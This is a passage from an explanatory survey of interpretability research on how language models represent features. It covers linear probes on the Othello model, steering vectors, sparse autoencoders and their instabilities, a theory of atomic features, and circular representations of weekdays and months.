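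Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same model, which has eight layers and 512-dimensional activations. They labeled each square by whether it held a disc of the player about to move ("mine"), held a disc of the opponent ("yours"), or was empty, instead of labeling it black, white or empty. They tested the probes on 1,000 new games.

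| Probe | Lowest accuracy at any layer | Highest accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most likely state of each square at that point in the game gives 61.8% accuracy. The 75% for black and white may not reflect any knowledge of colour. Over a full game, a little under half of the squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 73%.

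Describing discs as mine or yours gives the same information as describing them as black or white, provided one knows whose turn it is, but a linear probe may recover only the first description. Suppose the model linearly stores whether a disc is mine and whether Black is to move. A disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is yours and White is to move. If one draws the four combinations as the corners of a square, the black discs occupy two opposite corners and the white discs the other two. No straight line separates them, so a linear probe for colour fails, whereas a non-linear probe can combine the two facts.

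Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. In 1,000 positions, they added the "mine" or "yours" vector for one square to the activations at every layer and compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 that Li and others' more complicated non-linear method produced. Adding the "empty" vector to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

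The directions do not explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, it often arrives at the correct legal moves at least one layer before the probes first get the whole board right. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may have simpler ways of finding legal moves once few squares are empty. But interventions on the board directions still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without intervention.

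So whether the board has a linear representation depends on how one describes it. Nanda and colleagues give another example, in which a model of physics contains a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

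That conclusion could make the hypothesis empty, because one can pick any direction, define a feature as whatever produces large activations along it, and call that feature linearly represented by definition. "Mine" and "yours" have much stronger support. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which reports nearly the same accuracies, explains that the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs are one's own and which are the opponent's. The rules therefore justify this description independently of the probes, and the interventions confirm it. For a language model, nobody has a comparable set of rules that would suggest the right description in advance.

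### Making the hypothesis testable

If the weak form is taken literally, the Othello result establishes it by showing that at least one network represents some features as directions. No counterexample can refute a claim about only some features. The finding that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle counted against the strong form, but a defender of the weak form could reply that the day of the week is not one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues therefore question whether the weak form is a hypothesis at all.

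Most papers rely on this form, often to justify using linear methods. Evidence about one feature is a poor guide to another, even when both have the same name. For example, one study of gender tested whether "king" can be turned into "queen", while another examined gender bias in sentences about nurses. Success in one model also does not guarantee success in its successor. Lee and colleagues contrast this with physics, where the universe stays the same while researchers collect evidence about it.

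The strong form is easier to refute, but its defenders can also respond to an apparent counterexample by looking for a new description under which it becomes linear, as Nanda and colleagues did with Othello. This is sometimes a discovery and sometimes an evasion, and the hypothesis provides no way to distinguish the two.

Lee and colleagues propose to replace both forms with claims about one feature at a time. A researcher first has to specify the model M, the location l in it, the feature f and the distribution D of inputs. The researcher also has to specify whether the claim is about the formation of a representation (whether the feature can be read linearly off the activations) or about its use in producing the output.

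For **formation**, let emb(x) be the activation at location l for input x, and y_f(x) the correct value of the feature. The model linearly represents the feature if there are a matrix W and a vector b such that

E_{x∼D} [ ℓ_f( W emb(x) + b, y_f(x) ) ] ≤ ε.

Here ℓ_f measures the error of a single prediction, E is the average over inputs from D, and ε is the largest average error the researcher will tolerate.

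**Use** requires that the feature already satisfy the first condition. The researcher specifies an intervention I_f on the activation at l. The model uses the representation if replacing emb(x) with I_f(emb(x)) produces the corresponding counterfactual change in its output.

In the Othello case, let M be the Othello model, l the residual stream after four layers, D the distribution of test games, and ε a maximum error rate of 5%. The feature mine, yours and empty meets the formation condition, with an error rate of about 1%, but black, white and empty fails it at 25%. These results are compatible because they concern different features, and a researcher could have been wrong about either. The condition on use is harder to apply. Nanda and colleagues added their vectors at every layer, and found that the predictions changed only if they intervened at enough of them. Their experiment therefore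 does not establish use at any single layer, and it meets the condition only if l can stand for several layers at once.

The definition has other problems. A researcher can turn a failed test into a pass by choosing a larger ε, and "the corresponding change" is clear for a board game but less so for honesty. The formation condition would also count the day of the week as linearly represented, because a linear classifier can tell seven points on a circle apart. Lee and colleagues, however, list that circle as a counterexample.

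Still, their proposal is a considerable improvement because it ties every result to a specific set-up, which makes it possible to show that a claim is wrong. Early reports on Ørsted's effect similarly had to give the positions of the battery, wire and needle. Researchers could leave out descriptions of the set-up only if they had general rules about which set-ups produce linear representations.

### When representations are linear

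One such rule concerns how often two things appear together in the training data. Earlier work by Hernandez and others had examined facts that link a subject to an object, such as France to Paris. For some relations, a single linear formula approximately turns the model's activation for the subject into its representation of the object:

h_object ≈ W h_subject + b.

The formula worked well for countries and their capitals but not for companies and their chief executives, even though the models had learned both kinds of fact well.

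In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo and colleagues (2025) examined whether training data explains why a linear formula works for some relations and not others. For two sizes of OLMo, a language model whose training text and intermediate versions are public, they counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same sequence up to a given stage of training. For the older model GPT-J, they could only count over the whole training text. The average count for a relation correlated strongly with whether a linear formula worked for it. Above some threshold, a good linear formula was very likely even early in training, so the number of joint appearances seems to matter more than how long the model has trained.

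This is closer to the general rules that researchers look for in exploratory experiments than another example or counterexample would be. But it is still a correlation, and Lee and colleagues note that nobody has shown whether frequent co-occurrence causes the linearity. "Linear" also has yet another meaning here. The matrix W maps one whole activation to another, and there need not be a single direction for "capital of".

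*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes a 2024 theorem about models that assign the same probabilities to every text. Under certain conditions, a given linear property holds in all of these models or in none. Real models never match exactly, but the theorem suggests that some linear structure depends on what a model has learned rather than on the particular weights that one training run produced.

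### Random concepts

Some of the evidence that features are directions comes from the angles between them. If a model keeps unrelated concepts apart, one might expect their directions to be perpendicular, and Park and colleagues reported that they were. A second paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), extended their approach to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal", and reported perpendicular directions in hierarchies too. For example, the vector from "animal" to "mammal" was nearly perpendicular to the vector for "animal".

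Golechha and Nandi (2024), in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis on categories that should not show the same perpendicular pattern. Their follow-up with Lucius Bushnaq, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, describes two sets of these categories. One consisted of emotions, where joy and sadness should point in roughly opposite directions. The other consisted of five nonsense categories, each containing about a hundred random objects unrelated to the category's name. The pattern appeared practically everywhere. The conference version of the follow-up describes the earlier results as "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

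This is because random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular, which is also what makes room for superposition. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in n dimensions is typically around 1/√n. With 4,000 dimensions that is about 0.016, which puts the angle within about a degree of a right angle. One would therefore expect nearly perpendicular directions even if the model had learned nothing about the concepts. A change of coordinates such as whitening, which rescales activation space until the data vary equally in every direction, can also make random vectors nearly perpendicular.

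This removes one argument for the hypothesis but does not refute it, since probes and interventions do not depend on the angles between concepts. Yao and colleagues think the dispute is about which inner product to use when deciding whether two concepts are perpendicular. At the last layer, a model's predictions alone cannot determine which one to use, because they stay the same under any invertible change of coordinates.

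Feature directions that are not at right angles to each other are more informative than those that are. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that the directions of many features are correlated, in a pattern that closely resembles how people rate the meanings of words. These correlations also predict which other features will change when someone steers one. Random directions would probably produce neither result.

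### What reading and steering show

Researchers usually defend treating features as directions on the practical grounds that many methods built on this assumption work. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods for controlling models through their activations, concedes that not all representations are perfectly linear, but argues that many abstract concepts are close enough for these methods to work. If activations had no linear structure, it would be hard to explain why linear probes can recover places and dates from them, or why adding a single vector can make a chatbot refuse harmless requests.

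That success does not establish the strong form, because a model may also store information about a concept somewhere else, in a form that linear methods miss. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) tests the linear subspace hypothesis, which rules this out by holding that all the information about a concept lies in one linear subspace. Erasing such a subspace removed most of the information about whether a verb was singular or plural and about some kinds of sentiment in restaurant reviews. This result is impressive, but the hypothesis requires that erasure remove all of the information.

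Steering also fails more often than its best-known examples suggest. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered a Llama 2 chatbot on 36 sets of questions about its behaviour and personality. Each vector was the average difference in activations between paired prompts, one showing the behaviour and one not. The vectors worked on average, but the size of the effect varied from question to question, and many behaviours were hard to steer reliably. Steering worked better when the differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the vector separated examples of the behaviour from counterexamples. Braun infers that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

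Even reliable steering would not identify a unique direction. Braun made vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

In the cat and happiness example, the probe for happiness was (0, 1.25), so adding (0.6, 0.8) to an activation raises its happiness reading by 1. Adding (−0.6, 0.8) also raises it by 1, although the two vectors are about 74 degrees apart. The first vector leaves the cat reading unchanged, while the second lowers it by 1.2. A researcher who checked only whether the text became happier could not tell which of the two vectors the network uses to represent happiness.

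## A feature as an entry in a learned dictionary

Probes and steering vectors start from a concept a researcher has already chosen, such as gender or happiness, so they cannot find one that nobody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabeled activations, and researchers then read the texts that activate each direction to work out what it represents. Barez and colleagues trace the method to decades of earlier work on sparse coding, including a 1996 study of natural images by Olshausen and Field.

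### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train separately, once the language model is finished. They run the language model on a large body of text, record its activation vectors x at one location, and train the SAE on those vectors.

1. The encoder computes one number for every latent, s = σ(W_enc x + b_enc). The function σ, for example a ReLU, sets most of these numbers to zero.
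2. The decoder tries to rebuild the activation from the few numbers that remain, x̂ = W_dec s + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. So x̂ is a weighted sum of a few dictionary entries plus a constant vector. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of up to 98,304 entries for GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 768-dimensional activations. About 44 entries were active at a time.

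Training adjusts the weights to make the following as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(s).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity in the latents, often by adding up all the numbers in s, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Instead of using a penalty, TopK SAEs keep only the k largest numbers and set the others to zero. SAEs need some way to enforce sparsity because a dictionary with more entries than dimensions can otherwise rebuild the same activation in infinitely many ways.

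But a sparsity penalty can favour the wrong dictionary. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose the six directions are perpendicular. An SAE with six latents can learn one direction for each property and rebuild a blue square by activating "blue" and "square" at strength 1 each. If the penalty is the sum of the strengths, it is 2. An SAE with nine latents can instead learn one direction for each combination of colour and shape. Its "blue square" direction lies halfway between "blue" and "square", and rebuilds the same activation exactly at a strength of about 1.41. The penalty is then only 1.41, with one active latent instead of two. The training objective therefore favours the nine combinations over the six properties that the network represents.

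### How latents became "features"

In 2023, Bricken and others at Anthropic presented the SAE as a way to "generate learned features from a trained model". A year later, Templeton and others applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and called the dictionary entries "feature directions". *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) quotes both passages and follows them in using "feature" to mean a unit of the SAE.

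This usage reflected the hope that a large enough dictionary would contain the "true features" of the model, so that nobody would need to distinguish latents from features. Leask and colleagues do distinguish them, and define a latent as something that belongs to the SAE "rather than a feature of the data". The supposed true units of the network's representation are often called atoms, and a latent may or may not match one.

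If a feature is a latent, a model's features depend on how researchers train the SAE. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and others found one latent for San Francisco using an SAE with 1 million latents, two using one with 4 million and eleven using one with 34 million. Ronge and colleagues add that Anthropic considered even the largest of these dictionaries far from complete but did not explain what a complete one would be.

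The result also depends on how many latents may be active at once and on the training texts. An SAE learns to reduce its average error on those texts, so a subject that rarely comes up in them may get no latent.

These choices would do little harm if SAEs converged on one dictionary as researchers improved them. "Feature" could then mean an entry in that dictionary, and the San Francisco latents would be successive approximations to one such entry.

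### Same data, different latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in the random numbers from which training starts, which should not matter. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the same order.

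The latents of an SAE come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair them up. It found the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents were shared. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, and SAEs with about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%.

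Most latents either had a close counterpart or were paired with a largely unrelated latent, so the exact threshold probably matters little. When Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The degree of instability depends on the type of SAE. Longer training increased the overlap, but adding latents or allowing more of them to be active reduced it. SAEs with a penalty on total activity overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs with this penalty found that over 90% of latents were shared.

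Many of the unshared latents have poor descriptions, but others are easy to interpret, which suggests that they are not all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description accurately predicted where it would be active. The latent paired with it in the second SAE responded to fragments of longer words. Latents that were active more often were more likely to be shared, although there were exceptions.

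Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up activation space, rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses. Their experiment shows that no single training run can be trusted to produce such a list, but the list could still exist, since each run might find a different part of it.

### Splitting and absorption

The San Francisco latents are a case of splitting, in which one latent in a small SAE is replaced by several more specific ones in a larger SAE. Splitting is often harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for those that begin with a capital "L". Anyone interested in both kinds of token can combine the two latents.

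They also found a more serious problem, which they call absorption. To study it, they built artificial activations from four perpendicular features, each with strength 1 when present, and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. Then they made the second feature occur only with the first, just as the word "short" always starts with S. The latent for the first feature now stayed inactive whenever the second was present, and the direction of the latent for the second was the sum of both features' directions.

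The reason is the same as with the blue square. Activating a general latent and a specific one adds 2 to the sparsity penalty, while activating a single merged latent adds 1.41 and rebuilds the activation equally well. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss in this set-up.

They found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents, one latent seemed to detect tokens starting with S, but it was inactive on "short", even though the model could spell the word and a linear probe recognized its first letter. A different latent, which responded to forms of "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the S latent's, but its activation was about five times as strong as the S latent's normally is, so it supplied about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

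To check that the model relied on the "starts with S" component of the "short" latent, Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent while the model was naming the word's first letter. This changed the model's answer far more than switching off any other latent. When they removed the component before switching off the latent, switching it off made no significant difference. The network was using the "starts with S" information even though the latent that seemed to represent it was inactive.

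Chanin and colleagues detected absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, several hundred in all, and changing the number of latents or the sparsity did not eliminate it. A latent that seems to track deception could similarly fail to activate on some deceptive texts, and examining only the texts that do activate it would not reveal those failures.

### Looking for a canonical dictionary

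Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members cannot be broken down further). Differences between seeds count against uniqueness. They tested completeness and atomicity.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a smaller SAE's dictionary is complete by adding latents from a larger SAE, a procedure called stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the new latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the latent duplicates information already there and can replace its counterparts instead. The paper applies this test to SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small and to two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", while the closest match in an SAE with 768 latents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. In all, 657 of the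 1,536 latents had no close match in the smaller dictionary.

Some of the other latents in larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". To find out whether such latents could be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary of the first. It learned to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary from about four of its own 2,304 entries. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, Germany, electricity, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. The components of a latent for rugby included entries for sport, Ireland and words beginning with R. When the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's components and asked it to pick that latent from five options, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

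The evidence on completeness is stronger than the evidence on atomicity. The second SAE accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may also have a part of its own that the components miss. Even a perfect breakdown of the directions would not show that the network ever represents Einstein by combining "scientist" with "capital E". Leask and colleagues remain unsure whether canonical units exist and recommend choosing the size of an SAE to suit the task.

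### Labels that fail on new text

An SAE doesn't supply the meanings of its latents, and there are tens of thousands per layer, so researchers usually have a second language model label them. This second model reads passages on which a latent is active and proposes a label, which researchers can score by how well it predicts the latent's activity on other passages.

Ronge and colleagues tested such labels on public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, which have about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. Some labels fit their latents well. A latent in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

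A latent in layer 29 with the label "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". When the latent was suppressed, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin" in its continuation of a sentence about a funeral. The latent apparently responds to the letters "coff". Similarly, a latent for Morocco was active on "morsel" and "morals". A latent for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was active on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" alone. A latent whose label mentioned climate change was active on almost 97% of all tokens.

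Layer 18 alone had five latents with labels about coffee. For each label, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that fitted it especially well, such as "WiFi" for café culture. If the labels were accurate, each latent should have responded most strongly to its own ten terms, but the latents showed no such pattern.

These examples are not a representative sample, so they do not show how often labels fail. In the "coffin" case, the fault seems to lie with the label rather than the latent, because the latent's activity and its effect on the output both concern the same letters. If a feature is a latent, "coff" is a good feature with a bad label. Ronge and colleagues regard it as a failure because they expect features to correspond to human concepts. Relabeling may not fix the five coffee latents, since it is not obvious what labels would distinguish them.

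### The atomic theory

All of this evidence concerns what SAEs find. A network could still have a single true dictionary that SAEs find only in part, as *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues. The same three researchers distinguished storing a feature linearly from being able to read it linearly.

Their postulate builds on that work's definition of linear representation, in which an activation is a weighted sum of fixed vectors. It adds that a single dictionary of M such vectors, called atoms, describes every activation exactly. The weights, or strengths, are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any one input. The atoms' directions must also differ enough that no two combinations of up to K atoms give the same activation. Formally, if D is the matrix whose columns are these directions, there is a fixed γ > 0 such that ‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖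 for every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries. The limit is 2K because two lists with up to K non-zero strengths each can differ in up to 2K entries. The pentagon of five features in a plane fails this condition for K = 2, because features A and C, each at strength 1, give the same activation as B alone at about 0.62.

The first theorem is that the atomic dictionary is unique among efficient ones. Any rival that also describes every activation exactly, and whose directions are also different enough, faces three restrictions:

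- It cannot make do with fewer than K active entries per input.
- If it has M entries and uses at most K at a time, it is the same dictionary in a different order.
- If it has fewer than M entries, it must sometimes use at least 2K of them at once.

The theorem assumes that every combination of K atoms occurs, with strengths that vary freely. The colours and shapes violate this assumption, because nothing is both red and blue, and "blue" and "square" always have strength 1. They therefore don't refute the theorem, even though the nine-entry dictionary needs only one active entry where the original needs two. If a blue square had "blue" at 1 and "square" at 0.5, the fixed "blue square" direction could not rebuild it alone.

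Richness is a strong assumption about language because many properties of language exclude each other. For example, no word starts with both S and T. Peng and colleagues stress that the theorem does not prove that atoms exist, and they acknowledge that one could even take its striking conclusion as evidence against the postulate.

### Recovering the common atoms first

Real SAEs are probably much smaller than the full dictionary, and they only approximate activations. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, deals with this case. Let p_i be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. An SAE with m latents and the right sparsity, whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, recovers every atom for which

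p_i ≥ C · T(m),

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. As the SAE grows, T(m) shrinks and rarer atoms pass the test, while the common ones still pass. Larger SAEs should therefore add to the dictionary instead of replacing it.

Peng and colleagues explain the idea by imagining a person who looks out of the window every day and sees a tree beside a sidewalk. With a very small vocabulary, this person might invent the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would have to combine it with a second word, "nosidewalk". A vocabulary of "tree" and "sidewalk" also has two words, but describes a lone tree with only one of them. This gives the person a reason to adopt the ordinary words, as long as trees and sidewalks sometimes appear apart. The theorem therefore assumes that no atom always accompanies another.

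That assumption rules out "short" and "starts with S", so a third theorem covers hierarchies in which a general atom always accompanies a more specific one. It guarantees that a large enough SAE has, for each atom, general or specific, a latent that is active on nearly the same inputs, but it doesn't guarantee unique directions. So even if the atomic theory is true, the direction of a feature in a hierarchy is partly a matter of convention.

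This result differs from the proof that absorption lowers the loss because the two rest on different assumptions about strength. In the artificial data of Chanin and colleagues, both features always had strength 1, so the merged latent could replace the general one without any error. If "starts with S" instead has strength 0.5 and "short" has strength 1, the merged latent at strength 1 contributes too much of the S direction. The S latent would need a strength of −0.5 to correct this, but strengths in an SAE cannot be negative. Whether absorption disappears in large SAEs thus depends partly on whether specific features in real networks are sometimes stronger than the general ones they imply.

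### Tests on 512 to 131,072 latents

Peng and colleagues derived three predictions. Many latents in a small SAE should have matches in every larger one. SAEs trained on different texts should share the latents that are common in both sets. A general latent that disappears through splitting should return once the SAE is large enough.

They tested these on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into a single vector. The training data came from about 90 million texts. The smallest TopK SAE had 512 latents, of which 32 could be active at once, and the largest had 131,072, of which 128 could be active. They counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, the threshold Paulo and Belrose had used.

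In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of latents for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had matches in all five larger SAEs. When Peng and colleagues instead compared the texts on which latents were active, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

To test the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five selections of texts, for example with and without the datasets based on Wikipedia. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched from one selection to another. With principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%. Overlap between some of the selections may explain part of the agreement, but the comparison with principal component analysis suggests that it doesn't explain all of it.

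For the third, they looked for latents that matched known hierarchies of words, places and species. On average, the best single latent for a category fitted it most closely in the two largest SAEs, though some improvement is expected because a larger SAE offers more latents to choose from. The cases in which a lost latent came back are better evidence. In the SAE with 512 latents, the best latent for words beginning with "a" was active on 96% of those beginning with "ab". This fell to 24% with 2,048 latents and was back at 95% with 131,072. But the dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones, so much of the splitting that researchers have blamed on size may come from too tight a limit on the number of active latents.

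Peng and colleagues also repeated three of the Gemini SAEs with different seeds.

| Latents in the SAE | Matched with another seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

These figures largely agree with those of Paulo and Belrose, since the share of latents that reappear under a different seed falls as the SAE grows. But the number that reappear rises from 470 to almost 18,000. Especially in the larger SAEs, these tended to be the common latents, as the recovery principle predicts. The experiments therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. A large SAE seems to contain a substantial stable part and a long tail of rare latents that depend on the seed. It is not yet known whether the tail would also become stable with more latents and more training.

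### What a matched latent proves

The tests so far cover only embedding models. The SAEs studied by Paulo and Belrose, Chanin and colleagues, and Leask and colleagues were trained on activations from generative models, which compute a separate vector for each token at every layer. An embedding that summarizes a whole text may resemble a list of topics more closely than a vector that later layers still have to process. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream of language models next.

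The theorems also assume more exactness than real activations are likely to have. The postulate does not allow for noise, and the recovery principle requires exactly K active atoms on every input, although a long article presumably has more features than a three-word question. In simulations, SAEs tolerated some error in the choice of sparsity, but nobody knows the right value for a real model, so a defender of the theory can blame any missing atom on too few latents or the wrong sparsity. Peng and colleagues attribute the clusters of similar latents in Anthropic's SAEs to too strong a sparsity penalty. They offer a way to check such claims, because the directions of related latents should become less alike once an SAE has enough latents. For latents that detect the first letters of words, the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072.

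The predictions are also loose. If the share of inputs on which an atom is active falls with the square of its rank, the recovery principle guarantees recovery of a number of atoms proportional to √m, where m is the number of latents. For an SAE with 4,096 latents, √m is 64, but nearly 3,000 of them, about 70%, had matches in every larger SAE. Peng and colleagues expect that they can strengthen the theorem. For now, it predicts only that some latents will persist, so a much lower percentage would also have been consistent with it.

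A match at a cosine of 0.7 is far beyond chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it does not show that either latent is an atom. The direction halfway between two perpendicular atoms has a cosine of about 0.71 with each of them, so a latent for "sidewalktree" in a small SAE would count as a match for "tree" in a larger one. When Peng and colleagues counted only pairs in which neither latent had a second possible partner, the agreement between selections of texts hardly changed, at 25% to 57%. This excludes ambiguous matches, but two latents may still match because both SAEs learned the same mixture. If a quantity varies along a curve, several latents may each cover a stretch of it, and these could match from one SAE to another without being basic units.

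All these comparisons also use the same kind of instrument. Two SAEs may agree because both are built on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions, and Wimsatt warned about this kind of shared error. Agreement between different models is somewhat better evidence. In the largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs, about 11,000 latents, roughly 8% of each dictionary, were active on much the same texts. They included one for trade tariffs and one for trigonometric half-angle identities. Two separately trained models probably do not share these by accident. But both models processed the same texts, so the shared latents might reflect regularities in the texts without being the units in which either model computes.

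An intervention could help decide that, but an embedding is its model's final output, so there is no later layer in which to observe the effect. Such experiments are possible in generative models, and they can correct a misleading impression given by a latent's activity. When Chanin and colleagues intervened on the word "short", they traced the model's knowledge of its first letter to a latent whose label would not have suggested that role.

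## Circular, multidimensional and nonlinear features

The days of the week repeat, which makes them hard to store along one direction. Suppose a network instead places them on a circle in a plane, with day k at the angle 2πk/7 and Monday as day 0. Monday then lies at (1, 0), Wednesday at about (−0.22, 0.97) and Saturday at about (−0.22, −0.97). To add three days, the network rotates the plane by 3 × 2π/7, or about 154 degrees. The same rotation takes Wednesday to Saturday and Saturday to Tuesday.

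A single direction cannot both tell the days apart and preserve this rotation. The horizontal coordinate is the same for Tuesday and Sunday (0.62), for Wednesday and Saturday (−0.22), and for Thursday and Friday (−0.90). A straight scale from 0 to 6 separates all seven days, but it puts Sunday and Monday at opposite ends although they are neighbours, and adding three moves Saturday from 5 to 8, past the end of the scale.

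In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in language models and concluded that some features have more than one dimension. They therefore had to explain how a two-dimensional feature differs from two separate one-dimensional features.

### Features that do not come apart

Engels and colleagues define a d-dimensional feature as a function that assigns a list of d numbers to some of a model's inputs. The feature is active on those inputs. They call it reducible if one can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

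- **Separable:** the two parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b).
- **Mixture:** on a share w of the inputs b is always zero, and these inputs do not overlap with the rest. In symbols, p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b), where δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0.

The paper gives the latitude and longitude of a place as an example of a separable feature. Its example of a mixture is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own direction and a poodle has a value of zero along the directions for other breeds. A feature is irreducible, and so truly multidimensional, if no combination of rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

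A circle on which every angle is equally likely is irreducible. Its coordinates are not independent, because knowing the horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the vertical one. It is not a mixture either, because a straight line meets a circle in at most two points, which make up a negligible share of the inputs. But under a literal reading of the formula, seven isolated points, one for each day of the week, are a mixture, because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the inputs.

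In practice, Engels and colleagues replace the two conditions with scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between *a* and *b* across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of inputs that fit into a narrow band around some straight line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. These scores make reducibility a matter of degree, and they depend on which texts the researcher uses. Engels and colleagues concede that their definition is purely statistical and does not refer to interventions.

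The definition leads to a revised form of superposition, in which an activation is still a sum,

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …,

but each f_i can now be a list of several numbers. The matrix V_i places that list in its own small subspace, and the subspaces of different features are nearly perpendicular. Features with a single dimension remain as a special case.

### Weekdays and months in three models

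Engels and colleagues looked for candidates by grouping SAE latents with similar directions. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. These three groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combination of the two scores. Engels and colleagues do not know why they found so few other interpretable groups.

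They then gave models problems such as "Two days from Monday is", using all 49 combinations of a day with a number from one to seven and all 144 combinations of a month with a number from one to twelve.

| Model | Weekday problems solved | Month problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Random guessing would solve about 7 of the day problems and 12 of the month problems. GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the arithmetic, so finding a circle in a model does not show that the model calculates with it.

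Engels and colleagues tested this in the two larger models by intervening on their activations. They trained a probe to map the activation for the starting day onto a circle, then replaced its position on the circle with that of another day. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, so it no longer carried information about the original day. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. In one layer of Mistral, they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, where no day normally lies, and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle.

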